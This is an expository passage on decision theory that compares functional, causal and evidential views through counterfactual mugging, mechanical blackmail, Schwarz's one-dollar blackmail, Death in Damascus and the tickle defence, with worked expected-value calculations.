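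To reach this answer, the agent has to imagine that the second box would probably be empty if she took both, even though she can see that it is full. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this because the predictor examined the same reasoning she is now carrying out, and if that reasoning led to "two boxes", she would probably be looking at an empty box. A causal theorist replies that the box is already full, as she can see.

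The hitchhiker problem has the same structure. The rescue corresponds to the million, and the payment to the $1,000 left behind. The better policy also has the same advantage in both problems, $979,010. So anyone who would pay the driver but take both boxes needs to explain the difference. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that we are responding to how the stories are told. We picture a death in the desert in one and a pile of money left behind in the other. Refusing to pay the driver also means betraying a person who saved your life. They think intuitions this sensitive to presentation deserve little trust. But a causal theorist can use the same point against them, since gratitude may be what makes paying the driver seem right. The equivalence shows that the two problems should have the same answer, but not which answer is correct.

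### Counterfactual mugging

The hitchhiker who pays has already been saved, and the one-boxer can see her million. In Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), the agent who pays gets nothing in return. Dai later used the same problem, with the same sums but the sides of the coin swapped, to illustrate UDT. A perfectly reliable and honest predictor, usually called Omega on LessWrong, asks the agent for $100 if a fair coin lands tails. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing was worth nothing.

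Nesov rules out the usual reasons for paying. The agent hears about the game only after the toss, so she could not have signed a contract that penalised her for refusing. She will never meet Omega again. The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which other versions of her exist in other branches, gives her no reason to pay either, because Nesov stipulates that the coin lands tails in nearly all of them. Her only reason to pay is that paying would have seemed to her the best policy before the toss. CDT and EDT recommend refusing, but FDT's formula recommends paying, because what Omega would have done on heads depends on her function's output on tails.

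One reader defended paying by imagining that the coin had landed heads and Omega had given the agent nothing because she would have refused on tails. She would then wish she were the sort of person who pays, which requires paying when asked. Another reader objected that the coin has already landed, so the two outcomes are no longer equally likely. According to the LessWrong wiki, Yudkowsky has argued that most people would agree to pay if frequent offers from Omega were a regular part of life. That may be true, but a causal theorist would also have a reason to pay if paying today made Omega more likely to predict that she would pay in the future.

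A third reader invented "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose an agent will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. A policy of paying Omega is then worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth p × $10,000, so paying is better only if p is below about 33%. Defenders of paying replied that Omega has turned up and that nothing suggests No-mega exists. But on this view the agent should take into account that she is dealing with Omega and disregard that the coin landed tails, although she has learned both. A theory that evaluates policies from earlier beliefs has to specify how much earlier, and its advice can depend on which point it uses.

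Gauthier would not go this far. On his view, as the philosopher MacIntosh (2022) summarizes it, it is never rational to act on an intention if one expects to end up worse off than if one had never formed it. The hitchhiker passes this test because without the intention to pay she would probably be dead. Nesov's agent fails it because after tails she is $100 worse off than someone who never meant to pay. The LessWrong wiki's *Counterfactual Mugging* similarly distinguishes "all-upside" cases, in which following the earlier policy benefits the agent in her current situation, from "mixed-upside" cases, in which the benefit goes to other possible versions of her. One can therefore accept FDT's advice about promises without accepting its advice to pay Omega.

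### Mechanical blackmail

FDT's advice about blackmail also goes beyond Gauthier's test. In a case that Yudkowsky and Soares call mechanical blackmail, a blackmailer has information that incriminates both him and the agent. He has written a program that will publish it, costing each of them $1,000,000, unless she wires him $1,000 within 24 hours. He cannot stop the program once it is running. He does not want to be ruined, so he starts it only if he predicts that she will pay. She learns by letter that it is running.

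Causal and evidential theorists pay, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer targets them because he can foresee this, and both would have paid beforehand for a way to bind themselves to refuse. The functional agent refuses without having bound herself. If her output on receiving the letter were "pay", the blackmailer would send it and she would lose $1,000, but because her output is "refuse", a blackmailer who predicts perfectly never sends it.

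An imperfect predictor will sometimes threaten someone who would refuse to pay. Suppose he always threatens people who would pay, and wrongly expects payment from a refuser with probability e. Paying then costs $1,000, and refusing costs e × $1,000,000 on average. The functional agent refuses only if e is below 0.1%. At an error rate of 0.09%, refusing costs an average of $900, so she refuses. Yudkowsky and Soares add that she would pay at 0.011%, but refusing would then cost only $110 on average. They presumably meant 0.11%, which gives $1,100.

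At the 0.09% rate, nine refusers in every 10,000 receive the letter. Each knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that paying $1,000 would prevent a $1,000,000 loss, but refuses and takes the loss. Yudkowsky and Soares accept these losses because the policy of refusing costs less on average. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz has objected to FDT with a similar case in which paying would cost only $1.

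The same reasoning gives a general rule. Let a be the probability that someone who would pay receives a threat, and b the probability that someone who would refuse receives one. Let c be the cost of paying and d the cost of a threat that the blackmailer carries out. If paying always prevents the harm and refusing never does, a policy of paying costs a × c on average and a policy of refusing costs b × d. The agent should refuse only if:

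b × d < a × c

Dividing both sides by a × d gives b/a < c/d. The left side is small when a reputation for refusing keeps blackmailers away, and the right side is large when the demand is high compared with the harm. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gives an earlier version of the case, in which an AI researcher demands $100 million from a stock-trading AI and threatens to release a virus that would cost it at least $150 million. With a loss of exactly $150 million, the AI should refuse even if the researcher misjudges refusers half the time.

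| Case | a | b | Average cost of paying | Average cost of refusing | FDT's advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect predictor | 1 | 0 | $1,000 | $0 | Refuse |
| 0.09% error | 1 | 0.0009 | $1,000 | $900 | Refuse |
| 0.11% error | 1 | 0.0011 | $1,000 | $1,100 | Pay |
| Same letter to everyone | 1 | 1 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | Pay |
| Virus, 50% error | 1 | 0.5 | $100 million | $75 million | Refuse |

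If the agent's policy does not affect whether it is threatened, a equals b and the two cancel out. Refusing is then better only if the threatened harm, d, is smaller than the demand, c, and a causal theorist would give the same advice. So FDT does not recommend refusing every threat. When the harm is a thousand times the demand, it recommends refusing only if the blackmailer is very good at predicting who will pay. Suppose that one blackmailer in 500 sends his letter to everyone and the rest predict perfectly. Refusing would then cost $2,000 on average, compared with $1,000 for paying, so the functional agent should pay.

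If only one blackmailer in 10,000 were indiscriminate, the functional agent should refuse to pay, at an average cost of $100. If she then receives a letter, she can be sure it came from an indiscriminate blackmailer, who would have sent it whatever her policy. A causal theorist would use that information and pay. The functional agent still refuses, because she uses the letter only to identify which output she is choosing.

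### Three arguments for keeping to the policy

Yudkowsky and Soares give three arguments for leaving the $1,000 in the transparent Newcomb problem, two of which also apply to threats. They first note that causal and evidential agents would both commit to one-boxing if warned in time. If it is rational to make that commitment, they argue, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had made it, since the predictor responds only to what the agent will do. The functional agent needs neither a contract nor advance warning. She can also keep resolutions that a causal agent cannot. If getting fit is worth $1,000,000 to her and takes a few dozen trips to the gym, and skipping a trip is worth $1,000, she goes today because she expects to decide the same way next week. This works only if the two weeks do not differ in any relevant way.

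They also think that a correct theory of rational choice should endorse its own use. CDT would advise an agent who expects to meet predictors to stop following CDT in future problems, though not in problems already under way.

The step from making a commitment to acting as if one had made it is doubtful. Signing a contract before the prediction causes the predictor to fill the box, but taking one box afterwards does not. Lewis had objected to a similar step in Gauthier's work on deterrence. A country may do well to intend to retaliate if attacked, although retaliating after an attack would achieve nothing. Gauthier argued that the act is rational because the intention is. "I move neither way," Lewis replied in *Devil's Bargains*, insisting that whether the intention is rational and whether the act is rational are separate questions.

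Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, put the objection as a story. Two people on a desert island can read each other's intentions. One makes himself always carry out his threats, and plans to use a bomb to enslave the other. The other protects himself by becoming someone who always ignores threats. In a momentary lapse, the first man threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Becoming a threat-ignorer was sensible, but Parfit denied that it is rational to ignore this threat and die for a coconut. Gauthier once accepted that it was, but later changed his view. By the rule above, a functional agent would keep the coconut if such lapses were rare enough. Like Parfit, Joyce and some other causal theorists accept that it can be rational to bind oneself to an irrational act. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to reserve "rational" for decision procedures that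 our best theory endorses, which is partly a choice about how to use the word.

One argument for the functional view starts from the economic principle that a rational agent should never expect to be worse off for learning something. An evidential agent facing transparent boxes would pay for a blindfold. If the predictor takes the blindfold into account, she will take one box while wearing it and can expect $990,000. Without it she will take both and can expect $11,000, so the blindfold is worth up to $979,000 to her. A functional agent has no use for one. But this argument doesn't count against causal decision theory, since a causal agent takes both boxes with or without a blindfold. An evidential theorist can also question whether the principle applies here. It is most plausible when learning something changes only what the agent knows, but in this case the predictor fills the box according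 to what she would do if she could see.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the argument from utility gives the other two arguments their force. Functional agents end up richer because they nearly always find a full box, while causal and evidential agents nearly always find an empty one. They write that any parent would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT, and that it would be strange if parents had to hide the textbooks on the "correct" theory from their children for the children's own good.

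This comparison averages over everyone who faces the predictor, including people who find an empty box. Among those who find a full box, two-boxers leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers. Among those who receive the blackmailer's letter, people who pay end up $999,000 better off than people who refuse. A causal theorist can be glad that his daughter is disposed to leave the $1,000 and still think she would do better to take the money when the full box is in front of her. To answer him, a functional theorist has to explain why an agent who knows which situation she is in should choose by an average that includes other situations.

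## The causal view: other people's choices are already settled

Causal theorists see no reason to average over situations the agent is not in. By the time she chooses, the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, and nothing she does will affect her twin in the other room. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, a reprint of their 1978 paper, start from the ordinary idea that someone weighing a major decision should ask what would happen if she did each act, and much of the causal case consists of taking that question literally.

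### Judging a choice by what it can change

The philosopher James Joyce, whose treatment of Death in Damascus came up earlier, is one of CDT's main defenders. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, states the theory in a sentence. Agents should choose acts that causally promote good outcomes, even if those acts are signs of bad outcomes that they do not cause. His formula is:

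CDT: EU(A) = Σ P(K) × U(A, K)

Each K is a "dependency hypothesis", a complete account of how the things the agent cares about might depend on what she does. In the twin dilemma, only two matter. Either the twin will cooperate whatever the agent does, or the twin will defect whatever the agent does. "My twin will do whatever I do" is not a third hypothesis, because neither twin can affect the other. The agent may be almost certain that their choices will match, but that is a belief about two separate events. She gets $1,000 more by defecting under either hypothesis, so she should defect.

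Yudkowsky and Soares argued that any parent would be glad to hear that a daughter followed FDT. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill answers that this depends on what the parent knows. He points out that a parent who could see into the opaque box when the daughter could not would hope that she followed CDT, because she would leave with $1,000 more whether the box was full or empty. The daughter can work this out even though she cannot see into the box. A causal theorist can fairly ask why she should act against the wishes of someone who cares only about her and knows more than she does.

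The two sides also disagree about what "would happen" means. In 2018 Wolfgang Schwarz published his referee report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He imagines an agent looking at an empty box and asks what would happen if she took only that one. The natural answer is that she would get an empty box. He allows that, with a very reliable predictor, we can also read the question in a "backtracking" sense, reasoning from the act to whatever must have led up to it. In that sense, she would have found a million. Lewis had drawn the same distinction and found only the ordinary sense persuasive.

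Schwarz also rejects the charge that causal theorists imagine the agent's act changing while her decision function stays the same. When he imagines her taking one box, he also imagines her decision function returning "one box". He holds only the prediction fixed, and a predictor can be wrong. This is a good answer when the predictor is fallible. But if the predictor is perfect, the causal theorist has to imagine it making a mistake, which Yudkowsky and Soares regard as the basic flaw in CDT.

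One-boxers point out that they are the ones with the millions. Lewis replied that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because there was no million in the box when they chose. The predictor, Lewis argued, had reserved the riches for the irrational. He wondered whether one-boxers could at least accept that a good enough predictor can reward irrationality, whatever rationality turns out to be, but concluded with regret that they need not.

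His argument imagines a predictor who announces that he will leave the million only for people he expects to choose irrationally by EDT's standards. If one-boxing is irrational, the predictor will fill the box for one-boxers, which makes one-boxing excellent news and therefore rational. If two-boxing is irrational, he will fill it for two-boxers, which makes two-boxing rational. If the two are equally good, neither is irrational and he never leaves a million, but then two-boxing is better by $1,000, which contradicts the assumption. Nobody can set up such a game, so an evidential theorist can consistently deny that predictors reward irrationality in this way. Lewis called the result a "standoff". In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow tries to get past it with a new causal theory on which the sign of a rational agent is the wealth she creates in the long run, not the wealth she ends up with.

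Yudkowsky and Soares think that Lewis's complaint about having no choice would also apply to causal agents. In a deterministic world, a causal agent will perform only one act, but she decides by imagining others as well. They argue that if this gives her control over her act, then imagining different outputs gives a functional agent control over her decision function. A causal theorist can answer that the causal agent's act at least affects what comes after it.

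*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) defends CDT by moving in stages from a case where everyone seems to agree that CDT is right to Newcomb's problem. The first case is a smoking lesion that affects only people's desire to smoke, and a later one is a lesion that affects the rule people use to decide. Anyone who rejects CDT in Newcomb's problem has to explain at which stage it started to go wrong. The paper suggests concentrating on the lesion that affects the decision rule, and predicts that FDT will recommend smoking there too, since the decisions of other people who share the agent's rule do not matter to her. A functional theorist can answer that CDT goes wrong at the stage where somebody decides whether to put the million in the box by working out what the agent's decision function will return.

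### Schwarz's one-dollar blackmail

Schwarz's report advised the journal to accept a resubmission after major revisions, but the editors rejected the paper. His best-known objection to the theory itself, which he separates from his complaints about the paper's presentation, is a blackmail case. You have committed an indiscretion that would ruin you if it came out, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. Schwarz thinks you would be insane not to pay. FDT recommends refusing because people who refuse are unlikely to receive such threats. "How is that even relevant?" Schwarz asks, since you are already being blackmailed and can no longer choose not to be.

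He later clarified that the blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, so someone who follows FDT could find herself in this position. He also specified that she is certain she will never face anything like it again, so refusing has no value as a signal to other blackmailers.

FDT gives this advice in fewer cases when the price is only $1. If ruin costs $1,000,000, the rule in the previous section implies that under FDT she should refuse only if the blackmailer mistakenly threatens fewer than one refuser in a million. But a refuser whom such an accurate blackmailer does threaten knowingly loses $1,000,000 to save $1. Schwarz admits that this is "not much of an objection", since functional theorists would call paying irrational and neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

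He is more interested in a question about evolution. Real situations resembling blackmail and the prisoner's dilemma have come up often in our history, so one might expect natural selection to have favoured creatures that refuse blackmail and cooperate. Schwarz answers that selection could have achieved this by changing what creatures want, without changing how they choose. A causal agent who cares enough about her twin will cooperate. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the dilemma, cooperating costs the agent $1,000 and gives her twin $1,000,000, whatever the twin does, so she will cooperate if she values a dollar for her twin more than a tenth of a cent for herself. Schwarz's version requires her to care much more. Two prisoners get one year each if both stay silent and five each if both confess, while a lone confessor goes free and the other gets ten. Staying silent is at least as good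 as confessing, whatever the other does, only if each prisoner cares about the other's sentence at least as much as her own.

A different emotion, pride, can protect a causal agent from blackmail. In Schwarz's example, Stormy can expose Donald's indiscretion, but if he refuses to pay, she will be exposed as a blackmailer. If Donald is so proud that he would rather ruin them both than pay, refusing is his best choice under CDT, and Stormy, who knows this, leaves him alone. (In the mechanical blackmail case, the agent's pride would have to be worth more than $999,000 to her.) Schwarz concludes that causal agents with a vengeful streak are no more likely to face blackmail than functional agents. If he were designing an agent for a world like ours, he would build a causal one that cares what happens to others. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such situations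 hardly ever arise.

This shows that people could have come to cooperate and resist threats without following anything like FDT. It does not settle what a selfish agent should do, which is what the two theories disagree about. Schwarz accepts that purely selfish agents might do better over a lifetime in our world if they followed FDT. The two designs also behave differently when a blackmailer sends the same letter to everyone. Refusing then deters nobody, so a functional agent pays, but a vengeful agent still refuses. When the vengeful agent brings ruin on herself, she gets the outcome she prefers, whereas a functional agent who is ruined gets one she would have paid a great deal to avoid.

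### Good dispositions and right acts

Schwarz's designer gives an agent useful feelings, so every act the agent chooses is rational by CDT's standards. Many other useful dispositions lead to acts that are irrational by those standards. Parfit argued that it can be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it, as when his islander learns to ignore threats and then faces a deadly threat over a coconut.

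Gauthier denied this, holding that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that it is rational to have. Parfit showed how hard it is to say which dispositions qualify. Gauthier first counted any disposition that a person had good reason to expect would improve his life, which implied that the islander should die. He then required that the person still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition had made his life better. Parfit then supposed that ignoring threats had once saved the islander's life. On Gauthier's revised view, the islander should still keep the coconut and die, because the past benefit outweighs the cost.

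Gauthier could instead have required that the disposition benefit the person at the time he acts. That would spare the islander, but it would undermine Gauthier's main argument, which was about keeping promises. Being trustworthy benefits people when they make agreements, but often not when they have to keep them. By this standard, the farmer who is about to retire to Florida could break his promise to his neighbour once his own crop was in.

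In Parfit's other example, a robber threatens to kill a man's children one by one unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that will make him temporarily insane. The robber sees this, realises that threats are now useless and will soon leave. Before the robber leaves, the man, now insane, burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Taking the drug was rational, and Gauthier's view implies that burning the manuscripts is rational too, since it results from an advantageous state of mind. Parfit finds that hard to believe. FDT is less vulnerable to this objection because its advice covers only what the agent's reasoning should output, and a man who burns his work because he values it is no longer following that reasoning. But FDT and Gauthier's view give the same answer about the islander, as long as such threats are rare enough.

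MacAskill uses distinctions from moral philosophy to extend Parfit's point. A theory can assess acts, characters, rules or ways of deciding. It can also give a standard for success without giving a method. In chess, checkmate is the standard for success, but a beginner does better by following rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out too early. CDT and EDT are standards for acts. MacAskill thinks that when Yudkowsky and Soares praise FDT for getting the most utility, they are usually asking which method would serve an agent best over her life. In that case, he writes, FDT "is not playing the same game" as the other two theories. He adds that none of the three would be the best method, because no human brain could carry out their calculations from moment to moment.

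He proposes applying CDT to everything. In a prisoner's dilemma, the right act is to defect, but the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates, provided that other people can tell what she is like or that her opportunities depend on her record. He sees no paradox in a rational disposition leading to an irrational act, since the two are evaluated separately. Functional decision theorists would not accept this proposal. Levinstein and Soares present FDT as a theory of which act to choose, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that refusing the blackmailer is rational after the letter has arrived.

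A proposal that circulated on rationalist forums in 2026 moves further towards the causal view. It treats FDT as a theory of commitment. A person resolves, once and for all, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. She then pays the driver who rescued her from the desert and refuses the blackmailer, as FDT recommends. But she can agree with Parfit that the act, considered by itself, is irrational, and she needs no view about what depends on abstract functions.

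Causal theorists should find much of this acceptable, because making the resolution affects anyone who predicts her later, though it cannot affect anyone who already has. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem examined her last year and she makes the resolution today, she has no causal reason to make it cover that prediction, yet FDT tells her to take one box anyway. Supporters of the proposal think this hardly matters, since almost nobody has been predicted in such detail. They also assume that people can bind themselves just by making a resolution, but whether people can do this is a question for psychology.

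### A theory that recommends its own replacement

Functional theorists see a weakness in this division between acts and dispositions. CDT recommends that a causal agent who expects to meet predictors stop following CDT, and a theory that recommends its own replacement looks like a poor candidate for the theory of rational choice. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast this agent with a functional agent who has received a blackmail letter. The functional agent does not want to switch to CDT just long enough to pay, because when she imagines her decision function returning that plan, she also imagines many more blackmailers writing to her. As far as they know, FDT never recommends its own replacement in fair problems.

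Parfit had already considered an argument of this kind. Gauthier once defended his theory on the grounds that the standard theory of self-interest, which judges each act by its expected benefit to the agent, implies that people should adopt his instead. The philosopher Shelly Kagan pointed out that this defense cannot work. The two theories contradict each other, so if the standard theory is true, Gauthier's is false, and if the standard theory is false, it doesn't matter what it implies people should believe. Parfit added that we can have practical reasons to hold a belief, because holding it would benefit us, without having any evidence that it is true.

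Kagan's objection defeats any attempt to derive FDT from CDT's advice, but a functional theorist can argue differently. She can say that the purpose of a theory of choice is to guide choices, including the choice of how to make decisions, so a theory that cannot recommend itself has partly failed. The causal theorist will say that CDT guided that choice perfectly well, since it specified which disposition the agent should acquire. He can also point out that every theory fails to recommend itself in some situation. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that a mind reader could pay $1,000,000 to everyone who follows EDT, and a functional agent who expected to meet one would have good reason to switch to EDT. So the functional theorist's argument has force only if Newcomb's problem is fair in a way that the mind reader's game is not.

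### Death in Damascus and the refused coin

The disagreement so far leaves CDT with consistent advice about each act. In Death in Damascus, its advice keeps changing with what the agent expects to do, and a short calculation shows where her two options balance. Yudkowsky and Soares value survival at $1,000,000 and put the cost of fleeing to Aleppo at $1,000. Let x be the probability she gives to staying in Damascus. Because Death is never wrong, x is also her probability that he will be in Damascus. A causal agent treats his location as fixed when she compares her options:

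- Stay: (1 − x) × $1,000,000
- Flee: x × $1,000,000 − $1,000

The two are equal when 2,000,000x = 1,001,000, which gives x = 0.5005. At that point she is 50.05% confident that she will stay and 49.95% confident that she will flee, and each option seems to be worth $499,500. (Levinstein and Soares divide both sums by 1,000, so they get the same split.)

Nate Soares defended the functional treatment of this case in correspondence that MIRI published. He said that a machine following the plain CDT formula would never reach the balance point, because it would either crash or revise its beliefs forever. Joyce and the philosopher Frank Arntzenius each proposed an extra procedure that brings the agent to that point. She might then choose with a pseudorandom process that Death can predict but she cannot. She goes to Aleppo 49.95% of the time, and each time she pays $1,000 and still dies.

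The same figures explain why she refuses to pay $1 for a truly random coin, even though it would give her an even chance of surviving. On her causal calculation, tossing the coin is worth the average of staying and fleeing, because it gives her each of them half the time. An average can never be higher than the better of the two options. So whatever she believes about Death's location, the coin cannot seem worth more than going straight to the better city, and she will not pay even a dollar for it. At the balance point, the coin is worth $499,500 before its price and $499,499 after it. (Yudkowsky and Soares give $500,500 for the value of tossing either kind of coin, but their own payoffs lead to $499,500.)

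Yet she knows that she will die without the coin. If she used that knowledge to compare her options, she would value staying at $0, fleeing at −$1,000 and the coin at $499,499. Yudkowsky and Soares call it "wildly irrational" to turn down an even chance of survival to save a dollar.

Joyce (2012), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, denies that instability of this kind shows anything wrong with CDT. He argues against Arntzenius that an agent can rationally choose an act she knows she will regret. Rationality requires only that she maximise causal expected utility in light of all her evidence about what her acts are likely to cause. On his account, an agent who is sure she will stay has not finished deliberating, because she has not yet considered her own intention as evidence about Death. Once she has, she may rationally stay or leave, though Death has arranged matters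 so that she will regret either choice.

A causal theorist can defend refusing the coin in a similar way. Death is in one of the two cities, the other is safe, and the coin does not move him. The agent is certain to die only because she is certain to pick the wrong city. Schwarz reports that most causal theorists do not think CDT gets this case wrong, and says he knows of no case in which a properly stated CDT gives bad advice.

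Soares's correspondent, who was sympathetic to standard game theory, suspected that the problem is internally inconsistent for a causal agent. If so, it can never arise, and CDT's recommendation in it doesn't matter. Game theorists normally assume that agents have correct expectations and respond optimally to them, and no causal agent can do both when Death predicts perfectly. Soares replied that this depends on what counts as the best response. If the agent imagines Death's prediction changing along with her decision, then staying in Damascus is the best response to her beliefs, and her expectations can also be correct.

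The coin case is harder for the causal theorist than Newcomb's problem, where he can say that the two-boxer never had a chance at the million. The seller offers everyone the same coin, and those who buy it survive half the time, while those who refuse it always die. The causal theorist can still say that each person who refused would have lived by going to the other city, but these people knew when they refused the coin that they would not go there.

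### Where philosophers stand

The 2020 PhilPapers survey, a large poll of academic philosophers, asked about Newcomb's problem but not about Death in Damascus. Of the 1,785 people who completed it, 714 skipped the question or were not familiar enough with the problem to answer. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, the shares given earlier, 39.0% for two boxes and 31.2% for one, are of the other 1,071, and 30.8% gave some other answer. (A few people endorsed more than one.)

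Specialists lean much further towards the causal answer. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, an analysis on LessWrong, reports that 73% of the 48 decision theorists in the same survey favoured taking two boxes and 21% favoured taking one. This is some evidence that the causal argument gains support among people who study it closely, but the group is small, and people who find CDT convincing may be more likely to take up the subject. Respondents chose between boxes, not theories, and EDT also recommends taking one box, so the 21% could include few or no supporters of functional decision theory.

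## The evidential view: correlation is enough

An evidential theorist also takes one box and cooperates with her twin, because her choice is good evidence of what the predictor or the twin has done. She doesn't need to ask whether two systems carry out the same function, or what would follow if a function returned a different output than it actually does.

### Choosing by what one should expect

Carlsmith (2021), in *Can you control the past?*, imagines twins who are deterministic AI systems, exact copies in separate rooms with identical whiteboards and inputs. If one writes a sentence on its board, the same sentence appears on the other's, even if the rooms are light-years apart. Neither could make the two boards differ, even for ten million dollars. Carlsmith concludes that a twin who defects has misunderstood its situation, because outcomes in which the two act differently are not available.

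CDT gives weight to outcomes in which the twins choose differently. Suppose a causal agent is 99% sure that her twin will defect. She values defecting at $11,000 and cooperating at $10,000, since she gives herself a 1% chance of the million either way. But she also knows that if she cooperates, she will get the million. Carlsmith thinks it is silly to base a choice on a figure one doesn't believe. A causal theorist can answer that the $10,000 measures what cooperating would cause, not what it would reveal about her twin's choice.

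EDT does not require perfect copies. If one twin wears a blue hat and the other a red one, or if the copying introduces small errors, their choices will still usually match, and EDT weighs that correlation according to its strength. But according to *ECL potential objections and FAQ*, a guide to a proposal for cooperating with distant civilisations, it is unclear how the logical connection that FDT relies on between copies extends to near-copies, because FDT has no clear formalization.

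Arif Ahmed makes a case for EDT that involves neither a twin nor a predictor. Sylvester Kollin quotes it in a section of the same guide. Bob has a slip of paper with a proposition P written on it, and he offers the agent two bets on P, with payoffs in dollars.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Bet 1** | 10 | −1 |
| **Bet 2** | 1 | −10 |

P is the claim that the world's past will make her choose Bet 2. Bet 1 pays $9 more whether P is true or false, and she cannot affect the past, so Ahmed argues that any genuinely causal theory must recommend Bet 1. Yet if her choice has a sufficient cause in the past, she is certain to lose a dollar if she takes Bet 1, because P is then false, and certain to win a dollar if she takes Bet 2. An evidential theorist can choose Bet 2 on the strength of that correlation alone. A functional theorist can also choose it, on the grounds that what a given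 past leads to depends on what her reasoning returns.

A causal theorist would choose Bet 1 because P is about the past, which CDT does not allow a present act to affect. One reader of the guide was puzzled by this choice, thinking that taking Bet 2 makes P true. Kollin mentions the more serious question of whether this is a genuine decision problem, which Joyce has discussed. An agent who is sure that the past has already fixed her choice may be unable to treat both bets as open.

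Kollin also describes an argument from consistency. A causal agent uses causal probabilities to choose, but ordinary probabilities to predict her own later choices. In 2021 Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer used this mismatch to construct a Dutch book, a series of bets that she would accept one by one even though together they guarantee a loss. An agent who chooses a whole plan in advance, as some versions of CDT require, avoids this loss, so the argument counts more against making causal choices one at a time than against causal reasoning in general.

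### Predictors who do not run the agent's reasoning

If correlation is enough, it does not matter how a predictor works. MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that FDT makes it matter far too much. He supposes that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, and that the predictor knows only which the agent is. The predictor might instead know how the agent has behaved in the past, or have painted the transparent box the agent's favourite colour to make it hard to leave behind. Such a predictor only has to do better than chance to create a Newcomb problem. None of these methods involves anything like running the agent's algorithm, so on the most natural reading FDT treats the match as a mere correlation and recommends taking both boxes. MacAskill thinks that most ways of predicting people are like this. If so, FDT would recommend two-boxing in most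 versions of the problem that was supposed to motivate it.

The nationality case separates FDT from EDT only if the agent does not know her own nationality. If she knows she is Scottish and that the predictor used only nationality, her choice is no further evidence about the box, and EDT also recommends taking both. So suppose she was adopted and does not know where her family came from. Half the population is Scottish, 80% of Scots and 20% of the English take one box, and the predictor fills the box only for Scots. Taking one box is then evidence that she is Scottish, so its expected value under EDT is $800,000, against $201,000 for taking both. Under FDT, the box has a 50% chance of being full either way, so she should take both for the extra $1,000.

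Abram Demski, who defends updateless theories, suggested to MacAskill that functional theorists could accept two-boxing in such cases. MacAskill replied that FDT would then lose much of its motivation, because the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on whether the predictor was running a simulation. But the adopted woman is in much the same position as the smoker who does not know whether she has the lesion. Anyone who thinks the smoker should smoke has some reason to think this woman should take both boxes.

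MacAskill's second objection concerns the line between a prediction and a mere regularity. Suppose that some physical process, like the lesion, tends to make people take one box and also tends to put money in the opaque box. FDT recommends taking both boxes. If the process instead affects the money through another agent, who examines it, sees that it will make someone a one-boxer, and fills the box, FDT presumably recommends taking one. MacAskill finds it arbitrary that a go-between should matter so much, and he asks about go-betweens who only partly understand what they are doing. If the process were made more like a predictor in tiny steps, FDT's advice would also switch at some step, even though that step changed almost nothing.

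A functional theorist can say that what matters is whether the money would have been different if the agent's reasoning had come out differently. It would have been if the person filling the box works out the agent's choice, but not if they fill it whenever the process is present, without considering what it leads people to choose. There are also cases in between, since a poor model of the agent only weakens the dependence. Suppose that the prediction depends on the agent's decision function with probability r, and that otherwise the box is full or empty regardless. One-boxing then gains r × $1,000,000 and costs $1,000, so FDT's advice switches when r is 0.1%, where the two options are equally good and a small error about r costs almost nothing. EDT's advice switches in the same way when a predictor's accuracy passes 50.05%.

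This reply works only if dependence comes in degrees and there is a fact about how much dependence each case involves. MacAskill doubts the second assumption. Without a worked-out account of dependence, nobody can calculate r for a real predictor. The evidential theorist needs only a correlation, which she can estimate from past cases, though she still has to decide which of them resemble her own.

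### The tickle defence and its limits

Critics usually object that EDT counts correlations that have nothing to do with the choice, as in the smoking lesion. The tickle defence answers that an agent who has noticed her craving learns nothing more about the lesion by smoking. Ahmed applies the same idea to an everyday case, which Carlsmith retells. Someone wakes up to find all her clocks broken and wonders whether to run to work. People who run to work tend to be late already. Even for an evidential theorist, this correlation is no reason to walk, since many of those people run because they know they are late, and she knows she has no idea of the time.

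*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) makes a similar point about Yudkowsky's chewing-gum problem. The people in the study presumably did not know that gum protects against abscesses, so the gene probably worked by giving them a desire to chew. If someone reads the study, applies EDT and gives up gum, her reasoning explains her abstinence, so the abstinence is little evidence about her genes. Similarly, wet grass is no evidence of rain if one knows that a sprinkler has been on.

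The defence requires that the agent can observe whatever influences her decision. If a lesion changes how much she values smoking, and she acts on her values without being able to tell what they are, her choice may still be evidence about whether she has the lesion, and EDT may advise her not to smoke. The researcher Paul Christiano accepts this, since any decision procedure can look bad when the agent lacks a critical fact. Carlsmith is less sure, because not smoking seems like a mistake one should be able to avoid even without complete self-knowledge.

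A defence that always worked could also deprive EDT of the verdicts that made it attractive. If the agent knew everything that shaped her decision, she might learn nothing new about the predictor or her twin from her act. Following EDT, she would then take both boxes and defect. Oesterheld thinks the two kinds of correlation differ enough to avoid this. A gene influences a decision from outside, whereas two similar reasoners match because the same reasoning leads to the same conclusion. That is plausible, but it brings EDT close to the distinction FDT draws.

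### The cosmic ray problem

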